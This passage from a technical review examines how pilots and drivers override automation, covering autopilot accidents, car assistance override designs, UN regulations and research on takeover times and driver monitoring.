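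The displays could then disagree, because one of the two autopilot computers needed 15 pounds of force to drop altitude hold and the other needed 20. A push between those values could turn off the altitude-hold light on the captain's side and leave the first officer's on. A short chime sounded when the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its altitude, but nobody remarked on it. The first officer noticed that something was wrong about seven seconds before impact.

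The NTSB gave the crew's failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, so the low force threshold was only one factor in the accident. It recommended changing the altitude alert on Eastern's L-1011s so that a light would also flash below 2,500 feet, where the existing design suppressed it. Improving the alert rather than raising the threshold makes sense, because a higher threshold would have made deliberate changes harder without guaranteeing that a pilot noticed an accidental one.

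### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, was flying an approach to Nagoya when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which commands a climb away from the runway. The crew then engaged the autopilot with that mode still active. When the first officer pushed the column forward to continue the descent, the autopilot counteracted his input.

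Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission explained the conflict in its 1996 report. The column moved the elevators, while the autopilot moved the whole horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface they are attached to. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot turned the stabiliser from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees in the nose-up direction, close to its limit. Enough force on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in other modes, but not in go-around mode.

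The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but that did not move the stabiliser back. When the captain took over and abandoned the landing, engine thrust and the stabiliser together raised the nose to more than 50 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

A plausible reason for ignoring force in this mode is that a pilot who bumps the column close to the ground should not lose the autopilot. Nevertheless, Airbus had already issued a service bulletin in June 1993 for a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force (about 147 newtons). Airbus recommended the change but did not require it, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The French authorities made it mandatory after the accident.

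The modification restores the missing trigger, but the trigger requires 147 newtons, which is a lot of force. A pilot pushing with 100 newtons would still be working against the autopilot, and the stabiliser would still be moving. The Japanese commission also noted that the aircraft did not directly warn the crew that the stabiliser was moving.

### Aeroflot 593

On Aeroflot flight 593, force on the control wheels partly disconnected the autopilot. On 23 March 1994, the captain of the Airbus A310, which was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, let his children sit in his seat. His teenage son turned the control wheel while the autopilot was flying and the co-pilot was holding the other wheel. Together, the boy and the co-pilot applied enough force for long enough to disconnect the autopilot from the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft.

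The rest of the autopilot kept working, adjusting pitch to hold altitude as the aircraft rolled into an increasingly steep bank. By the time the crew realised they were turning, the bank was too steep for the autopilot to manage. The aircraft lost height in a series of stalls and dives, and all 75 people on board died.

The Russian investigating commission listed the captain's decision to let his son sit at the controls as the first cause. It also found that the A310 had no warning for this kind of disconnection, and that the flight manual and training gave the pilots too little information about it. The co-pilot had his hands on the wheel, but he could have mistaken the changing forces for the boy's movements. The same ambiguity arises during dual input, but here the autopilot was a third possible source of the forces.

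No A310 redesign is as clearly tied to flight 593 as the modification after Nagoya is to that crash. However, in 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightened its autopilot certification rule for new airliners to require both a visible and an audible warning for each pilot when the autopilot disengages. The revised rule also forbids an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. This requirement covers the conflict at Nagoya more directly than flight 593, where the danger came from the crew not knowing which half of the autopilot had yielded.

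### The Boeing 737 MAX

On two 737 MAX flights, the pilots' overrides worked only temporarily. Software called MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack during manual flight. False readings triggered it repeatedly on both flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes about nine seconds. The pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. Five seconds after the pilot released those switches, MCAS could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading. If the pilot corrected slightly too little each time, the nose-down movement would therefore accumulate. In a hypothetical case where the pilot reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the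 stabiliser is another 2.5 degrees nose-down after five rounds.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. Earlier 737s had a column cutoff that interrupted any automatic or electric nose-down trim when the pilot pulled back. Boeing disabled the cutoff for MCAS because MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling back at a high angle of attack. Pilots who had learned on earlier 737s had good reason to expect the cutoff to apply.

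Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, and that the crew countered it each time until they lost control. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew used two cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used these switches, but doing so disabled the pilots' electric trim as well and left only a hand-turned wheel, which becomes very hard to move at high speed. Flight data indicate that the crew later restored the power, and MCAS activated once more.

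In 2020 the FAA approved a redesign that changed several steps of the rule. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once for each high-angle event, so a pilot's override lasts. It also can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column alone, without using the trim switches.

### Suspending, blending and cancelling in cars

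Car systems respond to an override in three main ways, and one car may use all of them.

Suspended assistance pauses while the driver acts and then resumes. Adaptive cruise control, for example, generally stops controlling the speed when the driver presses the accelerator to pass another car, and resumes when the driver releases it. In some cars the cruise symbol turns blue during the pause to show that the system will not brake. This warning matters because even resting a foot on the pedal suspends the automatic slowing behind other cars.

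Cancelled assistance stays off until the driver turns it back on. In Land Rover's adaptive cruise control, braking cancels the system but keeps the chosen speed in memory. Pressing a resume button restores that speed and displays it for four seconds. The manual advises drivers to use the button only if they know the stored speed and intend to return to it. If a driver set 110 km/h on a motorway and presses resume on a slower road, the system restores the 110 km/h setting.

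Blended assistance combines the driver's and the automation's inputs without switching either off. The spring-like guidance in steering experiments is one version. Shoji and colleagues describe another, in which software converts the driver's torque into a steering angle and adds it to the automation's planned angle. For example, if the software allowed one degree for every 0.1 newton-metres (an invented figure), a driver who pushed with 2 newton-metres would add 20 degrees. The driver also feels a resistance that pushes back toward the planned path.

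Shoji and colleagues demonstrated this on a winding road, where a driver steered around roadworks for about six seconds while the automation remained active. The same arrangement can be dangerous when the driver releases the wheel, because the car returns to the planned path even if the obstacle is still on it. Shoji and colleagues rely on the route-planning software to make that return safe, which it cannot do if it has not detected the roadworks. Their design can also fade gradually into manual control, and can give the automation immediate priority when it has to avoid a collision.

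JTEKT's engineers argue that blending is better than a threshold because it keeps drivers involved. Fuchs and colleagues assume that switching in and out contributes to confusion, distrust and misuse, but they did not test this. They had six drivers steer a test car along a kilometre of straight road at 50 km/h, and measured how much power (torque multiplied by turning speed) each put into the wheel. Drivers put in more power with lane centring that assisted only when they applied torque than with conventional lane centring, but less than when steering manually.

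The result follows largely from the design, because the system assists only after drivers apply torque, which gives them a reason to apply it. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established measure of driver engagement. Their drivers were also told to keep their hands on the wheel, so the test could not show whether they would otherwise have let go.

The same engineers propose an override that changes the automation's goal. With the turn signal on, the driver steers against the resistance until the car is 0.2 metres off its planned path. The software then moves the planned path to the next lane, and the motor starts helping the driver get there. The driver therefore doesn't have to keep steering against the motor during a deliberate lane change, provided they used the signal and wanted to move fully into the next lane.

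### When only the steering cancels

An override often affects only lane centring or only adaptive cruise control, though many drivers use the two together and may think of them as one system. Tesla's owner manuals have described an example in which turning the wheel hard enough ends Autosteer, the lane-steering function, but leaves cruise control on until the driver brakes or cancels it.

There is a case for leaving speed control on when the driver overrides the steering. If every firm steering movement also cut the speed control, a car changing lanes would start to slow down in traffic. The danger is that a driver who feels the steering automation disengage may assume the speed control has too.

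Suppose a car is following a lorry at 22 metres per second with the cruise control set to 31. The driver steers firmly into an exit lane, which cancels the steering assistance. The lorry is no longer ahead, so the cruise control starts to accelerate towards 31. At an assumed acceleration of one metre per second squared, the car reaches 25 metres per second after three seconds, on a slip road where the driver expected it to slow down.

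UN Regulation No 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways without constant supervision. If the driver brakes while holding the wheel, the whole system switches off. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, only the speed control is overridden. The car keeps steering and issues a takeover request, a signal asking the driver to resume control. This is sensible, because otherwise nobody would be steering, but it means the effect of the brake pedal depends on where the driver's hands are.

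### What the UN rules require

Three UN regulations cover override in cars, and which one applies depends largely on the vehicle's level of automation. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including older kinds of lane assistance. Regulation 171 covers newer systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems.

Regulation 79 lets the driver override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. For lane centring and corrective steering, the effort needed must not exceed 50 newtons. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists amendments that aligned Regulation 79 with Regulation 171 from 26 September 2025.

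UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the same limit of 50 newtons. That is a force, and the corresponding torque depends on the size of the wheel:

torque = force × radius

| Wheel radius | Torque at 50 N |
|---|---|
| 17.5 cm | 8.75 Nm |
| 19 cm | 9.5 Nm |
| 22.5 cm, as on some trucks | 11.25 Nm |

On the 19-centimetre wheel, the 50-newton limit is about three times the threshold in the pothole example and more than eleven times the strongest pull in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment. Drivers in that experiment hit more obstacles when they steered against a force of about 4 newtons. The limit therefore ensures that most drivers can overpower the motor, but not that they can do so quickly. The regulation doesn't limit how long a driver may have to push.

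Regulation 171 treats steering and speed control separately. The driver overrides the steering assistance by steering, and the speed control by braking or accelerating harder than the system. The system may stay active as long as the driver's input has priority, and it may allow small steering corrections, such as avoiding a pothole. When the driver switches the system off, it must not automatically switch to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed.

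The original text required the driver to take a separate action before speed control could resume after braking. A revised version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) allows the system to resume by itself and accelerate gradually to its current maximum speed if braking reduces the speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds.

A drop of 30 km/h in two seconds is hard braking. It averages about 4.2 metres per second squared, not far below the 5 metres per second squared that Regulation 157 treats as an emergency manoeuvre. Most ordinary braking therefore now only suspends the speed control. A driver who slows from 100 to 80 km/h because of something beside the road may feel the car speed up again after releasing the pedal. A car approved under the original text would not have sped up again on its own, so drivers who switch between the two cannot expect the brake to have the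 same effect in both.

For steering, the revision does the opposite. If the driver overrides the system during a manoeuvre such as a lane change, the manoeuvre ends, unless the driver was helping it along or making a minor correction. If the driver rejects an announced manoeuvre, the system must not start the same one again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. Before its redesign, the 737 MAX lacked this kind of rule, under which a refusal holds until there is new information.

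The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the responsible UN committee adopted a new regulation on automated driving systems and a further series of amendments to Regulation 171.

Regulation 157 comes closest to the six-step rule. Its steering threshold must include both a force and a duration, and must vary with how attentive the driver is. The system counts the driver as attentive if, for example, their gaze is mainly on the road ahead or on the mirrors. The manufacturer chooses the values and has to justify them to the approval authority. Varying the threshold with attention addresses part of the pothole problem, because a torque from someone watching the road is more likely to be deliberate than the same torque from someone reaching for a bag. However, the same push may work at one moment and fail at another,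 and the driver cannot see how the system calculates the threshold.

The off switch needs protection against accidental use. UNECE suggests a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs, and the system must also make sure the driver is in control of the steering at that moment. Afterwards, corrective steering may remain active for a while and gradually reduce its support. The car must give the driver at least a visual signal that the system is off.

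As an exception, Regulation 157 lets the system reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that this input is about to cause a collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. These provisions could stop a startled driver from steering into a car in the next lane.

Suppressing a driver's input resembles a hard stop on an aircraft stick and has the same weakness. The system can suppress an input only because of a danger it detects, and it may have missed a different danger that the driver is avoiding. If it detects the car alongside but not the debris ahead, it would oppose the swerve the driver needs to make to avoid the debris. Under Regulation 171, by contrast, the driver always remains responsible and must have a way to override or switch off the system safely at any time.

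### Five tests for an override

A designer can check an override in a simulator or on a closed track. The override should pass all five of these tests with people who have not practiced the correct response.

1. Reachable. The person can start the override from the posture they are likely to be in, with their hands where they usually rest. For a driver, this means trying it with one hand off the wheel. For a pilot, it means trying it while holding the column with both hands.

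2. Recognised. The automation responds to what people do when they are alarmed, in every mode in which it can operate. At Nagoya, an action that worked in some modes failed in go-around mode. The trials should also include jolts and accidental contact, since a system can pass the emergency half of this test by yielding to everything.

3. Sufficient. The person's input can counter everything the automation has done, including any slow movement of a second surface or motor. A test that measures only the force needed to disconnect would miss a stabiliser that the autopilot has already moved to its limit.

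4. Announced. The person can say, without searching, which functions have yielded and which are still running. A suitable trial is to cancel the steering alone and ask the driver what the car will do about its speed.

5. Lasting. The automation stays overridden until the person hands control back or conditions meet a rule that the person knows. Testers should leave the original fault in place and wait, because a system that yields correctly may start again five seconds later.

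## Situation awareness and taking over after monitoring

An override can pass all five of these tests and still come too late. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed experiments in which drivers needed an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. A car at 30 metres per second travels about 80 metres in that time. The driver has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. A driver can see a stopped car but assume that the automation will brake for it, or recognise the danger but swerve into an occupied lane.

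### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes these steps harder. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. She cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over also requires skills the operator no longer practises, and it usually happens in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual.

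The operator also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who has been reading a message has only a few seconds to do the same. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, consider the driver's monitoring role the largest problem in how vehicle automation divides the work.

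There is less evidence that automation erodes manual skill than that it reduces attention. De Winter and colleagues found few experiments on skill loss, partly because a proper test would have to keep people off the automation, or on it, for a long time. In a 1958 laboratory study, people who returned to a tracking task after one or two years did worse for about the first 15 minutes. Even a short decline matters in a takeover that lasts ten seconds. Other research suggests that people retain continuous skills like tracking well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner, so a driver may still steer competently after months of automation but forget which control switches it off.

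### Measuring awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they infer it from answers, eye movements or behaviour.

One way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation and ask questions, as Sampaio did with helicopter instructors. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique works this way. Researchers can check the answers against the simulation. But because the displays are blank during the freeze, the questions test memory as well as awareness. A pilot who knows where to find the airspeed may not remember the number. The method also can't be used on real roads, because traffic can't be frozen.

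With live probes, researchers ask questions while the task continues. In the Situation-Present Assessment Method, the person can still see the displays, and researchers time the answer. Someone who knows the answer, or knows where to look for it, responds quickly. However, each question adds work, and asking about a car behind may prompt the driver to look in a mirror they had not been checking.

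Eye tracking works in real vehicles without interrupting the driver. It can identify a driver who never looked at a hazard, but it records only gaze direction, so it can't show how the driver interpreted the scene.

Takeover time measures how soon a person acts after a request or a hazard appears. A fast response may be a startled grab at the wheel, so researchers also measure takeover quality, for example by how hard the driver braked or how close the car came to a collision. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes, none of them a generally accepted standard. The indicators can conflict. One research group treated a longer minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while another objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Quality also depends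 on driving skill and on whether the next lane is empty.

### Does automation reduce awareness?

Endsley and Kiris tested Bainbridge's concern in a 1995 experiment in which participants chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task. They had different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies coded rules. The help ranged from none to full automation, in which the program decided without the participant. At the levels in between, the program recommended a choice, acted once the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant objected. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide without it.

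Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who had worked with more automation could still report basic facts about the situation, but understood less of what the facts meant for their task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from actively working through the information to passively receiving it. Keeping people involved in the decisions reduced the loss of situation awareness. The task did not require an urgent physical response, such as swerving, so the results are more informative about understanding than about reaction time.

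Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments from several fields in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked automation by degree, meaning how much of the work it did and how far that work extended from gathering information towards choosing and carrying out actions. A higher degree improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload, but it worsened awareness and performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them. By this account, a display that marks a hazard carries less risk than a system that selects the manoeuvre, although the latter will usually perform better in routine operation.

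De Winter and colleagues note that in other experiments, automated driving improved drivers' situation awareness when they had a reason to stay attentive, such as an instruction or an incentive. They think this is probably because drivers who no longer have to steer can pay more attention to the traffic.

Both results can hold, because automation frees attention and the driver decides where to direct it. It is harder to know how long a driver will keep watching the road. In Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, eight Dutch driving assessors kept checking the mirrors while a simulated traffic-jam system drove, although the rules of the experiment allowed them to look away. One attributed his alertness to his profession, and another said that ordinary drivers would check less often. The paper also cites an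 on-road study in which the longer new users of supervised automation used it, the more they did things unrelated to driving and the less uneasy they felt about not watching.

### What 129 takeover experiments found

The analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. It also compares pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is better evidence of cause than comparing drivers from different laboratories.

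| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | No |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | No |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | No |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Any takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | No |
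| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | No |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request alone | −1.41 s | Yes |

The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit. Drivers took longer to take over when the time budget was larger, so takeover time partly measures how quickly people choose to act, not only how quickly they can. In one experiment, people told to brake at a red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds. In another, people given a 60-second countdown took control after 19.8 seconds on average.

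The phone result has a more physical explanation, since a driver has to put the phone down before using both hands. Age had no consistent effect. The benefit of practice makes these figures harder to apply to everyday driving, because experiments often ask each participant to take over several times in an hour, whereas an owner may drive for months before the first urgent request.

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the mean takeover times, and that collisions come from the slow end of the distribution. Takeover times are right-skewed, with a few responses much slower than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer mean takeover times also had more variation between drivers.

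According to figures that Liang and colleagues reproduce from Li and colleagues' 2018 study, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their response times followed a right-skewed, log-normal distribution, about 8% of them would not yet have responded after 7 seconds. That share would probably be smaller in an emergency, since these drivers faced no urgent hazard, but a designer who used only the average would overlook the slow responders.

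Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, and treat the gap from the simulator results as a sign that real driving differs from simulation. Some of the gap may exist because manufacturers' test drivers are employed to watch for problems. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also cite on-road research in which drivers responded faster than in simulators and got faster with repeated rides.

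### How much warning to give

Researchers have often used a time budget of 7 seconds, which is 233 metres at 120 km/h. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.89 of the 7 seconds to respond, which left about 137 metres for the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues nevertheless found that these drivers had low situation awareness.

The recommended takeover time budgets in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate range from 5 to 15 seconds. The exact figures deserve little weight, because in six of the nine studies that compared several budgets, the recommended value was the longest one tested. Such a study can show that 7 seconds is better than 4, but not whether 10 would be better still.

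More time does not always help. An early request for a problem that the driver cannot yet see may look like a false alarm, and the driver may ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive budget:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

A buffer added to the predicted takeover time covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre calmly. The recommended time budgets exceeded the observed takeover times by an average of 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. With that buffer, a driver whom the system expects to need 3 seconds would get 9.

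At 130 km/h, a 9-second time budget means the car must identify the point where its automation will reach its limit from 325 metres away. A map can give that much warning of the end of a motorway. But if the sensors first detect an obstacle at 150 metres, the driver gets about 4 seconds, regardless of the budget the formula gives. Slowing the car during the takeover request would give the driver more time, but could surprise drivers behind.

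The time available affects what drivers decide as well as how they react. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports simulator experiments in which two groups of 54 people received driving suggestions from an automated system that was sometimes wrong. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best available, given how often the system was right. With less time, they used simple cautious rules, such as avoiding the other car whatever the system advised. The best choice depended on how much people said in a questionnaire that they valued safety and saved time, so 3.5 seconds is not a general minimum for a safe decision.

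### Hands on the wheel and stable control

Some studies measure takeover time up to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure it up to the first deliberate input, commonly a wheel angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point because getting hands and feet into position is largely a reflex, and the time it takes changes little between situations. Deciding how to use the controls takes longer and varies more.

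Even when drivers make their first deliberate input, they do not yet have stable control. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2021) recorded where thirty drivers looked on public roads before and after four takeover requests, and compared this with where they looked when driving manually. The car was a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, in which a hidden person drives while the car appears to drive itself. Participants took control by pressing two buttons on the wheel. In the published study, *Driver visual attention before and after take-over requests during automated driving* (2022), they warn that drivers may take over before they are aware of their surroundings or of a threat. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, research of this kind found that it took at least 15 seconds before drivers looked at the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving.

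Drivers who have just taken over need to check the mirrors and instruments, so looking away from the road is not always a lapse. The assessors in Bazilinskyy and colleagues' study made these checks almost automatically. In a doctoral thesis on automation in realistic environments, Pipkorn found that drivers who got a takeover request before the hazard appeared generally performed about as well as in manual driving. She concluded that earlier research had overstated the severity of automation's effects. Her finding applies when the system can detect in advance that the driver will need to take over.

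The largest set of real takeovers comes from cars that drivers must supervise constantly. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. An open-source driving system recorded them while either controlling the car or logging the manufacturer's automation. Wang and Zhou examined 6,206 in detail, leaving out those in which the driver took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

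In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often grew after disengagement. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter of conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

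The reason lies partly in the geometry. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces that closing speed, then time to collision is *s*/*c*, and it changes at the rate

−1 + *sb*/*c*²

Without braking, the time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the deceleration *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap. At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the driver has 3 seconds and needs to brake at more than 3.3 metres per second squared to increase that time. After one second without braking, the gap is 20 metres, the driver has 2 seconds, and the required deceleration has risen to 5 metres per second squared. The time to collision can therefore keep falling while a driver who is already braking builds up pressure on the pedal.

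The same geometry limits what we can learn about drivers from the 78.5%. Until someone brakes hard enough, any car still closing when the automation disengages has less and less time left, and Wang and Zhou had no matched group who drove the same approach manually. The figure is still a good reason to keep collision-avoidance systems working after the handover, as Wang and Zhou argue.

### Comparing takeover requests

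Yoon and colleagues tested seven kinds of request in 2019. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times:

| Request | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
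| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

People responded faster to every combination of signals than to any single signal, but only by fractions of a second, while response times within each condition had standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.35 seconds. Adding a third signal brought no further gain. People watching a video responded relatively slowly to sound, perhaps because the video also had sound.

The 1.41-second advantage over visual requests in Zhang and colleagues' analysis is much larger but comes from very few experiments. The difference probably depends on where the visual signal appears. A viewer notices a message in the middle of the video at once but may not see a lamp on the dashboard for seconds. The main argument against relying on sight alone is that people may miss the signal, like the pilots who missed mode changes without a vibration on the wrist.

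*Buzz Buzz* describes a study in which drivers rated warnings that used more senses as more urgent and more annoying, although annoyance rose less than urgency. Accepting more annoyance for more urgency makes sense when a collision is imminent. When a motorway exit is two minutes away, a quieter request gives drivers less reason to try to switch it off.

A vibrating seat can also signal on one side only, which might tell the driver where the danger is or which way to steer. Petermeijer, Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 24 drivers who had no instructions about direction. Sounds or vibrations came from the left, the right or both sides as the car approached a stationary vehicle. Almost everyone passed it on the left regardless of the signal, and most said they had not realised some signals were directional. Without an explanation, a vibration on the left is also ambiguous,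 since it could mean "danger on the left" or "go left". Helicopter pilots at DLR could identify the direction of pulses on a sidestick, but they were holding the control and knew what the pulses meant.

Drivers also want to know the reason for a request. The eight assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests in real Dutch traffic jams. Several said they immediately searched for the cause, and some were confused when they could see nothing wrong. One guessed at a motorcyclist, another at traffic lights. The search takes attention away from the road, and a short reason such as "tunnel ahead" or "lane markings lost" could shorten it. The sample is tiny, the participants sat in the back behind a screen, and the researchers used a language model to find the themes, though they checked the quotations against the recordings. The finding fits ordinary experience well enough to be worth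 testing on a larger group.

### When no request comes

A takeover request depends on the automation detecting its own problem. In a silent failure, an automation error that produces no warning, nothing triggers the request, so making it louder or delivering it through the seat does not help.

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was steering itself along a motorway in Mountain View, California, when it drifted left out of its lane, into the area between the main road and an exit. Because there was no longer a car ahead, the cruise control accelerated from about 62 to 71 miles per hour, towards its set speed. The car hit a damaged crash barrier and the driver died. The NTSB found that he had not braked or steered away and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The car gave no warning of the barrier, and its software had detected nothing abnormal.

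Silent failures may be common in milder forms. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30%, a vehicle visible on video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late, or did not match it. They could not tell which component was at fault. They also had no access to the manufacturers' internal signals, so some of these cars may have detected the vehicle.

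Some drivers do not take over even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers took part in three test-track experiments with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers in the main comparison, 21 crashed into the object with their eyes on it, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. A few may have thought a bag was not worth swerving for, but the researchers attribute the crashes mainly to drivers expecting the car to deal with the object after half an hour of faultless driving.

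These drivers completed the first step, noticing, but failed at the second. A person who is also doing another task may not even notice. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports on a study with Dresden University of Technology in which a secondary task made it harder for drivers to detect system errors.

### Showing confidence and intent

Continuous displays are meant to keep the driver informed before anything goes wrong, much as Norman wanted automation to do. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested one that showed the system's confidence, using 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. The drivers who saw a continuous indication of how well the car could cope with snow took control faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less, which was reasonable in snow.

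Confidence displays help with gradual problems that the system can measure, such as fading lane markings or falling visibility. They do little when the system is wrong but detects no error, as happened with the altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. A display of high confidence could even make matters worse by reassuring a driver who had begun to doubt the system.

A display of intent has an advantage here, because it can reveal an error that the system hasn't detected. If a screen shows the planned path, a driver can compare it with the road and notice that it leads into a barrier. But a driver who is looking at a phone will miss both the displayed path and the barrier.

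*Buzz Buzz* tested whether vibrations could inform a distracted driver about the road. Participants played Fruit Ninja in a simulator while an automated car drove, and some felt vibration patterns that signaled different road and traffic situations. They answered more questions about the situation correctly than participants without vibrations, looked up less often and played the game equally well. But recognizing a situation from a pattern is different from seeing how close another car is, and the experiment did not measure takeovers. Looking up less could also be a drawback if the car's sensors missed something and the vibrations relied on the same sensors.

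### Checking the driver

Cars that require supervision usually check for it by sensing hands on the wheel, tracking the driver's gaze with a camera, or both. Many hand checks rely on the torque sensor in the steering, which can miss a hand resting lightly on the wheel or register another object as a hand. In 2018 the US road safety agency ordered a company to stop selling a weight that clipped onto the wheel to fool such checks.

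Even a perfect hand sensor would not measure whether a driver is engaged. In the minute before the Mountain View crash, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 34 seconds, but not during the last six. The NTSB concluded that steering torque is a poor substitute for measuring a driver's engagement. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 76 drivers on a test track. After 30 minutes of supervised automation, the drivers faced an object that the automation had not sensed. Requiring them to keep their hands on the wheel did not influence how they responded to it.

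Keeping hands on the wheel saves a little time by shortening the last step of taking over, the movement to the controls. That movement was not the main cause of delay for drivers who didn't think they needed to act. Drivers holding the wheel can also feel the automation steer, as pilots can feel a linked column move, but in this experiment that feedback was evidently not enough to change their response.

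Cameras come closer to measuring attention. They can detect that a driver is asleep or reading, so the system can warn the driver before they need to intervene. The attention reminders in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but the 21 drivers who crashed would have passed checks of both gaze and hand position at the moment of impact.

Behaviour over a longer period may reveal more. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data from the whole drive for 54 of the same participants and found three patterns before the conflict that were associated with crashing. An algorithm using the previous half hour of data could in principle identify drivers who have stopped supervising, even if they are facing forwards. However, the patterns come from the same small group, on one track, with one type of conflict, so the algorithm needs testing on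 new drivers before a car relies on it.

A monitoring system also has to act on what it detects. A reminder to watch the road suits a driver who has looked away, but it cannot correct one who is already watching and expects the car to brake for an object ahead. That driver needs evidence that the car has not detected the object, or a car that can stop without help.

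## Shared control compared with handing control over

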